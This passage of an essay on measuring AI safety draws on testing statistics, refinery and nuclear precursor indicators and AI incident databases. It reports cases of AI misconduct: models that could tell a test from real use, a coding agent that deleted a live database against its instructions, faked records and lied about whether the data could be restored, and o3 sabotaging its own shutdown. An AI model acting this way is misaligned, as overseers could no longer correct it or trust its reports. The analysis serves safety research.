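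On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky compares this with the Volkswagen scandal. In 2015 the EPA found that Volkswagen had programmed engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught the company because they could test cars on real roads and work out how the cheating software functioned. But nobody can safely test an AI system by giving it a real opportunity to take control, and engineers can't yet read its internals well enough to find this kind of cheating. There is evidence that AI systems can tell a test from real use. The rest of the problem remains an argument, because no AI system has yet been given power as Lear's daughters were.

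**Are today's systems good stand-ins for later ones?** Karnofsky wrote in 2022 that few AI systems seemed to deceive their supervisors, so studying deception in them was like studying human medicine using only mice. He wanted researchers to deliberately train models to show early versions of dangerous behaviour. The problem has eased because newer models do produce deception and blackmail that researchers can study directly, but it could return with each more capable generation. Part of his worry was that once AI systems have roughly human abilities, companies may copy them into every kind of work before anyone has finished studying them.

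Systems far more capable than people might co-ordinate so well that using one to supervise another would be hopeless, or they might rearrange their own internals to mislead anyone who inspected them. Karnofsky compares preparing for such systems to preparing for first contact with extraterrestrials. So far this rests entirely on argument, and he says he doesn't sympathise with great confidence on either side.

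He ends with an analogy from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, with no references to check. Some applicants want to help, some only want to please the child, and some want the money, but all of them have reason to do well in the interview.

### Why product safety is a poor model

In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Korzekwa (2023) uses this view to object to a common kind of regulation. Many proposals assume that a company builds a system, evaluates it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. That assumption works for cars, because a faulty brake line doesn't endanger the public until the car is on a public road.

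Korzekwa's first objection is that evaluators can't yet establish how a finished AI system will behave. One of his examples is a simulated robot trained with human feedback to grasp an object. It instead learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people scoring it. His other objection is that a sufficiently capable system could do harm during development, perhaps by exploiting flaws in the hardware around it or manipulating the people who work on it. A count of harms to customers would miss this earlier harm.

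The robot and similar cases are adequate evidence that people can be fooled by a system they are scoring. Korzekwa had less evidence for the second objection. He relied on mathematical results about when seeking power is a good strategy, and on game-playing programs that exploited bugs to raise their scores. He accepts that rules modelled on product safety may be worth having alongside others, especially early on, and he doesn't propose a full alternative.

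### How much a clean record shows

There is a statistical version of this view that doesn't depend on deception at all. Suppose a system has the same small probability p of failing each time someone uses it, and that the uses are independent. The chance that it gets through n uses without failing is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance at 5 per cent:

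(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So:

p ≈ 3 / n

After 100 uses without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, though it may be far lower, even zero. The 95 per cent confidence in that limit means only that if the rate were higher, 100 uses would produce at least one failure at least 95 per cent of the time.

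Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a driverless fleet would have to cover that distance without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years. At the time, the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance could not rule out a death rate some 200 times the human one.

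Comparing rates of common harms takes much less driving. American drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so just under four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a driverless car matches them. This is why Waymo's record is convincing on injuries but still too short for a separate comparison of deaths. Its 271 million driverless miles are now close to RAND's figure, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

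The calculation also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same. In a 2025 discussion among safety engineers, one contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* called it a check on whether a claim would hold even in the best possible conditions, where every mile counts as evidence. The same engineer also thought the RAND approach unrealistic because it leaves out everything except the miles. Developers take many precautions before putting a car on the road, and these justify some confidence before the first mile.

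Some AI failures might be so damaging that they must happen less than once in a billion uses. By the same formula, showing this takes 3 billion uses without a failure. If a developer runs 10,000 test prompts before release and sees no failure, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 failures a day for a service with 100 million daily requests.

Once a chatbot is on sale, the number of uses is less of an obstacle. A service with 500 million conversations a day reaches 3 billion in six days. But somebody would have to notice every failure, and the conversations would have to resemble the situations that matter. Suppose a system misbehaves only when a particular condition holds, such as unsupervised access to a company's payments. Let q be the share of uses in which the condition holds, and r the probability that the system then misbehaves. The failure rate per use is

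p = q × r

and a clean record puts a limit only on the product. If the condition holds once in a billion uses, it will have come up about three times in 3 billion. A system that misbehaves six times in ten when it gets the chance would come through three such occasions unblemished with probability 0.4³, or 6.4 per cent. So 3 billion clean conversations can't quite rule out, at the usual 95 per cent level, a system that takes more than half its opportunities to steal. If companies then start giving it access to payments routinely, q rises and so does the failure rate, although the system itself hasn't changed. And if the condition has never come up, the record is no evidence about r at all.

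### Why testing can't establish very high reliability

Aerospace engineers had run into the same limit long before. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), Ladkin was disappointed that the RAND study cited none of this earlier work, including *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), by the software reliability specialists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini. They recalled in 2011 that they had been responding to a requirement that some safety-critical systems should fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing this by testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Even with a thousand copies of the system running side by side, it would take more than three centuries.

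Someone who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, and then watches a program run for t hours without failing, should give it a probability of t / (t + s) of running for another s hours without failing. After a year (8,760 hours) without failure, the chance of a failure during the next ten-hour flight is therefore about 1 in 880, while the requirement allows 1 in 100 million.

Littlewood and Strigini also examined the other kinds of evidence engineers rely on. Engineers can record failures while programmers fix the bugs, and project the improving trend into the future. But the trend can't get near one failure in a billion hours in a practical amount of testing, and the latest fix may have introduced a new fault. Engineers can also calculate a system's reliability from that of its parts. This works well for two pumps that wear out independently, but two copies of a program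 with the same mistake will fail together. Good engineering practice surely helps, but nobody can convert it into a failure rate that low. All this evidence together supports a stronger claim than testing alone, but Littlewood and Strigini concluded that it still fell far short of demonstrating such a rate. Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, agreed that it was still impossible to soundly demonstrate very high reliability before the software was in operation.

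The software may still be reliable, but nobody can prove it in advance. Britain's aviation regulator certified the Airbus A320, which depends on its flight software, even though the regulator's head of avionics, Brian Perry, admitted that they could not fully verify that software (quoted in *Design for Validation*). Avionics software is easier to verify than AI, because people write its code line by line and others can read it.

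### What the replies concede

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on alignment at OpenAI, thinks alignment is measurable for now. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026), which uses made-up graphs to illustrate his intuitions, he writes that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications. He sees no very significant *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its users or developers don't share. He therefore thinks developers can trust models to monitor other models, which matters because people can no longer check all the work themselves.

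Barak concedes that models already understand their own situation quite well, so if they began to scheme, it would be hard to measure their alignment, let alone improve it. He also thinks that alignment is improving too slowly to match the rising stakes, and that dishonesty and reward gaming remain unsolved. He and Karnofsky therefore agree that scheming would make alignment hard to measure, and disagree mainly about how close models are to scheming.

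The evidence that models aren't scheming is mostly evidence about their behaviour. It is useful today because a model that schemed clumsily would probably leave traces, but it becomes less useful as models become more capable. Using models as monitors has a further weakness that Littlewood and Strigini would recognise, since a monitor trained in much the same way as the model it watches may share its faults.

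Others reply that no mature safety field offers guarantees. Airlines and nuclear plants manage risk by putting several imperfect barriers between a hazard and a disaster. Bird mentions a nuclear reactor that is disposed to melt down if someone takes out its control rods. Its operators don't need to remove this tendency from the fuel, but they do need to know that the rods are in place. *Norms at a Price* similarly concludes that AI developers should make forbidden actions impossible instead of training models not to choose them. In Johnston's terms, this means accepting that the cup is fragile and inspecting the packing. Engineers can check whether an agent can reach the payments system even if they don't know what it would do there.

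If three barriers each miss one dangerous action in ten, and they fail independently, only one dangerous action in a thousand gets past all three. But supporters of this approach admit that a very capable system might find the gaps in all of them. They also expect some developers to put passing the safety checks ahead of safety itself. They claim that barriers can make AI safe enough for now, which is much less than Karnofsky wanted to know.

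## The view that early signs can stand in for the outcome

Engineers who inspect barriers can also count what happens at them. If an agent shouldn't be able to reach a company's payments system, they can record how often it tries, how often a filter stops it, and how often somebody had switched the filter off. The middle view of AI safety relies on records like these because most disasters take several steps, and the early steps happen much more often than the last one.

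Safety managers call a count of harm that has already happened, such as last year's injuries, a *lagging indicator*. A *leading indicator*, such as the number of safety valves overdue for inspection, should change before harm occurs. The worst accidents at refineries and nuclear power stations are too rare for their number to be a useful measure of safety, and both industries have spent decades working out which early signs deserve attention.

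### A refinery with a good injury record

On 23 March 2005, highly flammable material escaped from a vent stack at BP's refinery in Texas City and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170. All the dead were in or near temporary trailers, the closest of which was 121 feet from the release. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial accidents, urged BP to commission an independent review. According to the CSB, BP formed and funded one under James Baker, the former secretary of state.

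The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP had mainly used injury rates to judge how well its refineries were preventing fires, explosions and toxic leaks. The usual rate is the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked, about what 100 people work in a year. BP's injury rates had improved considerably, and its managers took this as a sign that the refineries were preventing such accidents well enough.

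But most of the injuries counted in such a rate come from slips, falls, strains and vehicle accidents. Training and protective equipment can prevent many of these, but they don't stop a tower from overfilling. The panel concluded that BP's injury rates had not predicted its performance on major hazards at any of its five US refineries.

There was better evidence available than the injury rate. In the ten years before the explosion, the same stack had released flammable vapour in four other serious incidents. Clouds formed at ground level, but none ignited. The tower that fed the stack had also repeatedly held too much liquid during start-ups. A vapour cloud that doesn't ignite adds little or nothing to an injury rate, even though most of the steps that lead to an explosion have already happened.

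BP tracked some measures relevant to major accidents, but apparently didn't understand or accept what they implied. Its system also merged the data as they went up the company, so the figures that formally reached the refining division's managers weren't broken down by refinery. Baker's panel thought BP was probably under-reporting near misses too.

An early sign is useful only if it is a step toward the accident that people fear. If an AI company's chatbot gives fewer offensive answers every year, users are better off, but the company has learned very little about whether its agents would break into another firm's computers.

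### Four tiers, from leaks to overdue training

The panel wanted the industry to agree on a set of leading and lagging indicators. The CSB also asked for a standard. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, published one, RP 754. API published a third edition in 2021, according to Inspectioneering.

The standard begins with *loss of primary containment*, the escape of material from the pipes, tanks or vessels that should hold it. It then works backwards from serious leaks to the habits that make leaks more likely. The thresholds below come from *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), a guide from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), which matched its definitions to RP 754.

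| Tier | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaks with serious consequences | A death or an injury that costs days of work; an official evacuation; a fire costing the company $100,000 or more |
| 2 | Leaks with lesser consequences | A lesser injury that still goes on the official record; a fire costing $2,500 to $100,000 |
| 3 | Challenges to the barriers | Pressure outside its safe limits; an emergency system that had to act; a pipe that fails inspection |
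| 4 | Weak operating discipline | Late safety training; unfinished repairs; missed emergency drills |

The arrangement draws on the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which each barrier has holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. Tier 3 events show where a hole has opened, and Tier 4 measures are meant to detect the neglect that opens holes. CCPS draws the tiers as a triangle, a shape also used for Herbert Heinrich's older ratio of minor to major injuries.

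For the top two tiers, companies calculate a rate by multiplying events by 200,000 and dividing by the hours worked. If a refinery's 1,000 staff each work 2,000 hours in a year and it has three Tier 1 events, its Tier 1 rate is 0.3. Anyone can compare that with another refinery's rate because the definitions are the same everywhere.

Each site chooses its own indicators for Tiers 3 and 4, because a plant that blends liquids needs different barriers from one that runs violent reactions at high pressure. According to the American Petroleum Institute's *API Presentation to U.S. CSB Panel Discussion* (2012), companies must publish Tier 1 and 2 figures every year, but need to give Tier 3 and 4 figures only to employees and their representatives. They may also share these with the local community. So the public sees figures on leaks that have already happened, but mostly not the figures that could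 warn of one.

That is a serious limitation for anyone who wants an outside check on a company. The standard is still useful to the company itself, and firms adopted it quickly. Those with 91 per cent of US refining capacity reported their 2011 figures to the API. But the tiers don't show how likely a Tier 3 event was to become a Tier 1 event, and without that probability nobody can estimate risk from a year of near misses.

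### What a near miss at a reactor is worth

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does estimate that probability. Its programme studies *precursors*, events that complete some of the steps leading to a serious accident. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) dates the programme to the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania.

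Nuclear plant operators report unusual events to the NRC. According to *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), NRC staff screened out 141 of that year's 165 reports and analysed the other 24. For each of these, they estimate the probability that the reactor core would be damaged, given what had already gone wrong. This is the event's *conditional core damage probability*. To estimate it, analysts match the failures that occurred to the accident sequences in a risk model (NRC, 1999).

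Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the grid. The plant has two diesel generators to keep the cooling pumps running, and each fails to start one time in 100. If neither starts, the staff have a four-in-five chance of restoring power before the core overheats. The probability of core damage is then

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.00002

or 1 in 50,000. If one generator was already out of order when the storm arrived, the probability is 0.01 × 0.2, or 1 in 500. Nobody is hurt in either case, but the second storm was a hundred times more likely to end in disaster.

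The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts an event as a precursor if the probability that it would lead to core damage is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if that probability is at least one in a thousand. When equipment is broken for a while but no event such as a storm occurs, the staff calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over that period.

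Analysts can add these probabilities up. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities for all the precursors in a group of reactors, and T is the number of years the reactors ran in total, the estimated rate of core damage is

(p₁ + p₂ + …) / T

Suppose three events occurred over 90 reactor-years, with a 1 in 10,000, 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 200,000 chance of leading to core damage. These probabilities add up to 0.000125, and dividing by 90 gives a rate of about 1.4 in a million per reactor per year. The absence of core damage would be much less informative on its own. By the earlier rule of dividing three by the number of trials, it would rule out only rates above about 1 in 30 per reactor per year, which is about 24,000 times the rate estimated from the three events.

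The extra information comes from the risk model, so the estimate is only as good as the model. In the storm example, suppose that bad fuel makes both generators fail together once in 1,000 times. The probability of core damage then rises elevenfold, from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 4,500. An analyst who forgot about the fuel could not detect the mistake from the final figure. The sum also leaves out every path to an accident on which no precursor has yet occurred.

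Engineers can test many parts of a reactor model, although nobody can test the whole model against a large number of meltdowns. Operators start their diesel generators regularly, so they soon learn whether a claimed failure rate of 1 in 100 is about right or badly wrong. The physics of a core without cooling stays the same from year to year.

Even so, the results depend on a few large judgments. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, the NRC evaluated 63,005 events and conditions between 1969 and 2005. It put the risk of core damage above one in a million for 262 of them and above one in ten for only three. If each event counts for the minimum of its band, those three make up more than four-fifths of the total, so a mistake about one of them would matter more than mistakes about a hundred of the others.

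The NRC has nevertheless used precursors to judge its own performance. Its strategic plan once set a goal of no more than one significant precursor a year. One of its annual reports listed 138 precursors over a decade, and the most recent significant one dated from 2002, when several faults coincided at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Core damage is too rare for a regulator to learn from it whether last year's policies worked, so precursors stand in for it, much as emissions stand in for global temperature.

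### Gauges that developers read themselves

In 2025 the French non-profit SaferAI proposed two kinds of indicator for AI in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. A *risk indicator* tracks a source of danger, such as a model's score on tests of hacking skill. A *control indicator* tracks the measures against it, such as the share of hacking requests that the safeguards block. A developer first decides how much risk it will tolerate, then uses that to set a threshold for each indicator. If the hacking score passes its threshold, the safeguards must block at least a certain share of hacking requests.

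An invented example shows why they are paired. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts to use a model for an attack, the safeguards block 99 per cent, and one in ten of the remaining 100 succeeds, making ten successful attacks. If the next model is good enough for half of the unblocked attempts to succeed, the safeguards must block 99.8 per cent to keep the number at ten. A company that reported only its blocking rate could show an improvement from 99 to 99.5 per cent even though successful attacks had risen from ten to 25.

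The large developers already use something similar in their safety frameworks, which set *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger protections. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-4o as low risk for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in August 2024, and rated its Deep Research system as medium risk in early 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cyber risk, the top of its scale. Google DeepMind's framework has covered models that might interfere with attempts to direct, modify or shut them down since September 2025.

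A capability threshold is based on what a model can do in tests. The developer usually designs the tests, runs them and decides what the results mean. It may err on the side of caution, as Anthropic did in May 2025 when it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons. But outsiders mostly rely on the company to tell them whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the company stands to lose by saying so.

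### A capability gauge that has run out of scale

METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of AI capability from outside the developers. It records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. Models usually do well on short tasks and badly on long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model has a 50 per cent chance of success. It calls this length the model's *time horizon*.

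A four-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance of finishing a job that takes a skilled person four hours. The model itself may take more or less time. Anyone who needed reliable results would have to give it shorter tasks.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In March METR changed some modelling assumptions, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent, a small correction compared with the sixtyfold rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

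The harder problem came in May 2026, when METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If a model can do nearly every task in the set, METR has to extrapolate from the curve to estimate the limit of its ability. METR published another figure in June, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but didn't regard it as robust, and had published no further update by early September. Methane satellites miss the small leaks, which matter least, whereas METR's measure becomes unreliable for the most capable models, which people worry about most.

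A longer time horizon is a precursor to some accidents, because an agent that can complete longer tasks alone can also do more damage alone. But the measure doesn't cover what a model tends to do with its ability, or whether anything would stop it. Unlike an emissions figure, it mostly measures usefulness. Gas companies don't sell the gas they leak, but AI developers sell longer horizons, and neither they nor their customers want the figure to fall. The time horizon can therefore serve as a risk indicator, but a separate indicator of control is still needed.

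### Indications and warnings

Intelligence agencies have long watched for early signs of attack, such as troop movements and stockpiles of military equipment. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) adapt this practice in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. They want to warn of situations in which an AI system has gone outside its authorised limits and its operators can no longer stop it or undo the results.

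IST distinguishes an *indicator*, a behaviour to watch for, from an *indication*, a documented case of it. Its seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation (competent pursuit of the wrong goal in a new situation) and gradual drift away from safe behaviour. IST intends the work for policymakers and researchers as well as developers, and plans to keep monitoring the signs itself.

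Some of the indicators resemble a refinery's Tier 3. An agent that acquires resources without authorisation, for example, should leave traces such as odd network connections, unusual requests for permission or copied data. If it asks for a password it shouldn't have and is refused, it has made a demand on a safety system. But the logs that would show these events belong to whoever runs the agent, so IST has to rely on published experiments and reported incidents.

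The warning scale goes from Level 0, where there is no sign of trouble anywhere, to Level 5, where control has failed and harm is spreading. At Level 1, the behaviours appear only in research. Level 2 requires isolated incidents in real use or several research findings about the same indicator. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, measurable harm, evidence of strategic concealment, and three or more indicators in one case.

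One of IST's own examples shows how hard the scale is to apply. In 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's live database although its instructions forbade any changes. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues interpret this as concealment and find deception, self-preservation and scheming in it. Those three indicators, together with the harm and apparent concealment, could put the case at Level 4. But they also call the event isolated and quickly contained, which suggests Level 2. The scale joins its conditions with "and/or", so two careful readers could reach different levels from the same facts. By contrast, a refinery manager can check whether a fire belongs in Tier 1 by looking up what it cost.

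The list of indications is also broad. It includes, as a case of goal misgeneralisation, a finding that about 12 per cent of roughly 7,700 AI-written code files contained security flaws. People also write flawed code, so without a comparison the figure is weak evidence about loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to say which level applies today. They warn that the systems concerned may already be in use at large scale by Level 4, so the clearest signs could come too late.

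### Grading the companies

Some published scores that seem to measure AI safety measure company practices instead. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asks a panel of experts to give the leading AI companies letter grades based on such things as how each company assesses risk, what it publishes, and how it is governed.

A grade like this mostly describes a company's conduct, so it is closer to a count of leak inspections than to a measurement of the leak. Because the grades depend heavily on disclosure, a company can earn a better one by publishing a policy it already followed, without changing its models, and could get no credit for making its models safer in private. The grades are useful to customers, investors and employees who want to know which companies take safety seriously, and it helps that outsiders do the grading. But nobody has shown that companies with higher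 grades go on to cause less harm.

### Without an accident model

The main objection to all these gauges is that nobody has a tested model of how AI accidents unfold. The NRC can rate a storm with a broken generator as a 1-in-500 event because it knows what the next steps would have been and roughly how often each one fails. For AI, even the list of steps is uncertain. IST admits that future systems could escape control by routes nobody has foreseen.

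The research group Palisade tested whether models would let themselves be shut down in the middle of a task. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions made sabotage less common in some models but didn't eliminate it. To treat this result as a precursor, an analyst would need to know the chance that a model does the same in ordinary use, the chance that the other barriers then fail, and the chance that serious damage follows. If each is uncertain by a factor of ten, their product is uncertain by a factor of 1,000. The same result could then be consistent with one disaster in 1,000 years or one a year.

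Unlike a failing pump, a human attacker or a scheming model might also wait to act until another barrier is under repair. Multiplying the failure rates of the separate barriers would then understate the danger, and the figures would look most reassuring when somebody had already found a way through.

Supporters can reply that early signs are useful even without probabilities. Refineries use RP 754 to find and fix the equipment that causes the most trouble, and they don't need to know how many deaths this has prevented. Four unignited vapour clouds were reason enough to change a vent stack. This reply works well for an engineer deciding what to repair next, but less well for a regulator comparing two companies, because the company with more recorded near misses may be more dangerous or may just keep better records.

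Another reply is that developers could write down their own accident models and check them against events. Ortega proposes that before releasing an advanced system, a developer should set out a structured argument that it poses no unacceptable threat to national security. The argument might include the claim that the system can't help a technically skilled person who isn't a security expert to find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakens a claim would count as an incident, even if it did no harm, and the developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could investigate the cause and require changes.

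This defines a near miss without requiring anyone to estimate its probability. It also gives a government part of the job of reading the signs. But an event that happened in a way nobody had thought of might never count, because it wouldn't weaken any claim. The proposal also covers systems only after public release, so it might not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

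A better accident model would need data, but AI models may be replaced before anyone has collected much. The barriers around them, such as filters, permissions, network restrictions and human approvals, change more slowly. The agent incidents of 2026, some of which had warning signs, involved failures of such barriers. If developers recorded every failure in a common form, data on failure rates could accumulate over several generations of models, as it did for diesel generators. The rates would still need correcting, because each new model tests the barriers harder than the last.

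## Whether incident counts can become rates

Nobody yet collects reports of failed barriers from AI companies in a common form, so outsiders have to rely on harms that someone has noticed and written about. Two public databases record these harms, and both have grown quickly. Outsiders would have to turn the databases' counts into rates to learn whether AI is getting more dangerous.

### Two counts made from the news

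The AI Incident Database accepts reports of any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Anyone can submit a report, and a public leaderboard encourages people to submit more (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). By 13 October 2025, the database held 1,200 incidents backed by 5,300 reports (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*).

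The yearly count of AI incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. The computer security blog RockCyber takes both figures from the 2026 AI Index, Stanford University's annual statistical report. RockCyber notes that the database defines incidents broadly, so the total includes damage to reputations and rights as well as safety failures.

The total also depends on how much work the collectors do and on what interests journalists. According to RockCyber, new entries dipped in 2022 because collection was limited, not because incidents had become rarer. TIME reports that incidents in which malicious people used AI have risen eightfold since 2022. If that figure comes from the same database, part of the rise is due to the low count in 2022. The AI Incident Database's analysis of its own reports found that robots were among the most prominent subjects between 2015 and 2018. Coverage of them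 then fell sharply, which the analysis attributes to a change in journalists' interests.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the other database is compiled. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups stories about the same occurrence into events, about 1,000 of which concern AI. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into *incidents*, where AI led to harm, and *hazards*, where it plausibly could have. The models then read the individual articles, and the event's label changes if most of the articles point to a different one. Finally, another model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and merges any duplicates.

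The OECD's monitor counts hazards as well as incidents, so an event that hurt nobody can add as much to the total as an injury. It gathers articles for four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later coverage will probably enter as a separate event, so a scandal that runs for months may count several times. The OECD used an older kind of machine learning for sorting until November 2024 and is still reprocessing earlier material with the new method. A rise across that date could come partly from the change.

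The OECD doesn't verify the news stories, and it accepts that the monitor probably captures only some of the world's incidents. It also gives two different daily totals, around 10 incidents and hazards in one place and an average of 30 elsewhere. A reader who used the first figure for one year and the second for a later year would wrongly conclude that the total had tripled.

### What a rise in the count could mean

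Abraham and colleagues name three things that can move an incident count. AI may do more harm each time someone uses it, people may use it more, or a larger share of the harm may reach the database. Together they give the count:

count = harm per use × amount of use × share reported

The incident count rose by 55 per cent, from 233 to 362. If use of AI tripled over the same year and the share of incidents reported stayed the same, harm per use fell by almost half (1.55 / 3 = 0.52). But if the share reported also halved, perhaps because journalists had lost interest in chatbot stories, harm per use rose slightly.

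| Change in harm per use | Share reported halves | Share reported stays the same | Share reported doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use grows by half | up 107% | up 4% | down 48% |
| Use triples | up 4% | down 48% | down 74% |

All six results fit the same two counts. None of the assumptions is extreme for a technology that spreads this fast, and we can't determine from the counts alone which assumption is right.

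The OECD offers a partial correction by comparing coverage of AI incidents with all AI news. It says on the monitor's website that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of that news.

Dividing the number of incidents by all AI news corrects for growing press interest in AI, but not for changes in how much people use it. Suppose the press covers 1,000 AI events a day, 20 of them incidents, and a year later covers 2,000, 30 of them incidents. The number of incidents has risen by half, but their share has fallen from 2 per cent to 1.5. Safer products could explain the lower share, but so could a busy year for product launches and share offerings.

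Shares are also hard to interpret when researchers compare kinds of harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the stories into 14 themes and finds that some take a growing share of the coverage while others shrink or come and go. If stories about deepfakes double, the share about privacy can fall even when just as many people lose their privacy as before.

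### Press reports against California's collision record

Driverless cars make it possible to test how reliable press reports are. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total miles once a year, and penalizes those that don't. Abraham and colleagues, who include the AI Incident Database's founder, Sean McGregor, treated these reports as the most accurate record available. They examined how much of the same information they could recover from the press reports in the database.

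Abraham and colleagues compared the two records from January 2019 to February 2025. (They call this 85 months, but the dates span only 74.) The press record never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the monthly figures was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two rise and fall in perfect step. Because journalists may take a while to notice a crash, the researchers also shifted one series against the other by up to six months. A two-month shift gave the highest correlation, 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

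The other test uses a method from public health. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments rarely knew how many people had the virus, but they could still tell whether an outbreak was beginning, growing or settling down, and act on that. Abraham and colleagues define six such phases for a type of AI incident, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" and two "endemic" phases to "rare and mitigated". Using the same rules, they assigned each month one phase from the press record and another from the collision reports.

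The two phases matched in 15.3 per cent of the months, and luck alone would have produced 9.7 per cent. A statistic called Cohen's kappa expresses this as the share of the possible improvement on luck:

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The two records agreed 13 times in 85 months, compared with about 8 times expected by chance.

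Some of this failure was unavoidable. The press record had no incidents in 46 of the months, which the rules label "no evidenced occurrence". Those months could not match California's record, because the state received collision reports every month. The press incidents also come from several places, while the collisions come only from California. The press list includes Teslas under human supervision and a case about the navigation app Waze and a wildfire. So the result doesn't show that journalists overlook serious crashes. But anyone who tries to judge a danger from the database faces the same mismatches, usually without a state record to check against.

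In October 2023 a car run by the robotaxi company Cruise struck a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet, and Cruise suspended its operations. Its collisions in the state record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The press record rose slightly over the same period, possibly because the suspension was itself news, though the rise was small enough to be chance. Someone with only the press record could not have told that a large part of the danger had just been removed from the roads.

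Abraham and colleagues also divided the press incidents by California's driverless miles. Between December 2020 and November 2024 there were 39 incidents and 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly rate fell by an average of 0.023 a month, or about 1.1 over the four years. That would be a big improvement if it were real, but if the true rate had been flat, chance would still have produced a trend at least this steep about 27 times in 100 (p = 0.274). With only 39 incidents, such a test would usually fail to detect even a gradual halving of the rate.

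The paper's main text nevertheless presents the decline in the incident rate as a sign that more driving, not worse safety, explains the number of incidents. The appendix, which reports no significant trend in either the count or the rate, is more reliable, especially because the incidents come from several jurisdictions and the miles from only one. A proper crash rate, like the one in Waymo's comparison with human drivers, uses crashes and miles from the same roads.

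Abraham and colleagues recommend that a panel of experts read the reports along with everything else they know and then declare a phase, as health officials do. To show that this could work, they read the driverless-car reports themselves and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first incident in California in February 2016, an incident that showed Cruise's arrival in June 2022, and Cruise's departure in October 2023. This is a sensible way to work out roughly when driving expanded or shrank. It is much less useful for measuring safety, because they assume that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, so that changes in the number of incidents mostly reflect changes in mileage. We need a rate to find out whether the cars are getting more or less dangerous. They also analysed the state's data in the same paper, and a fairer trial would have used experts who hadn't seen those data.

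### Deepfakes and GitHub stars

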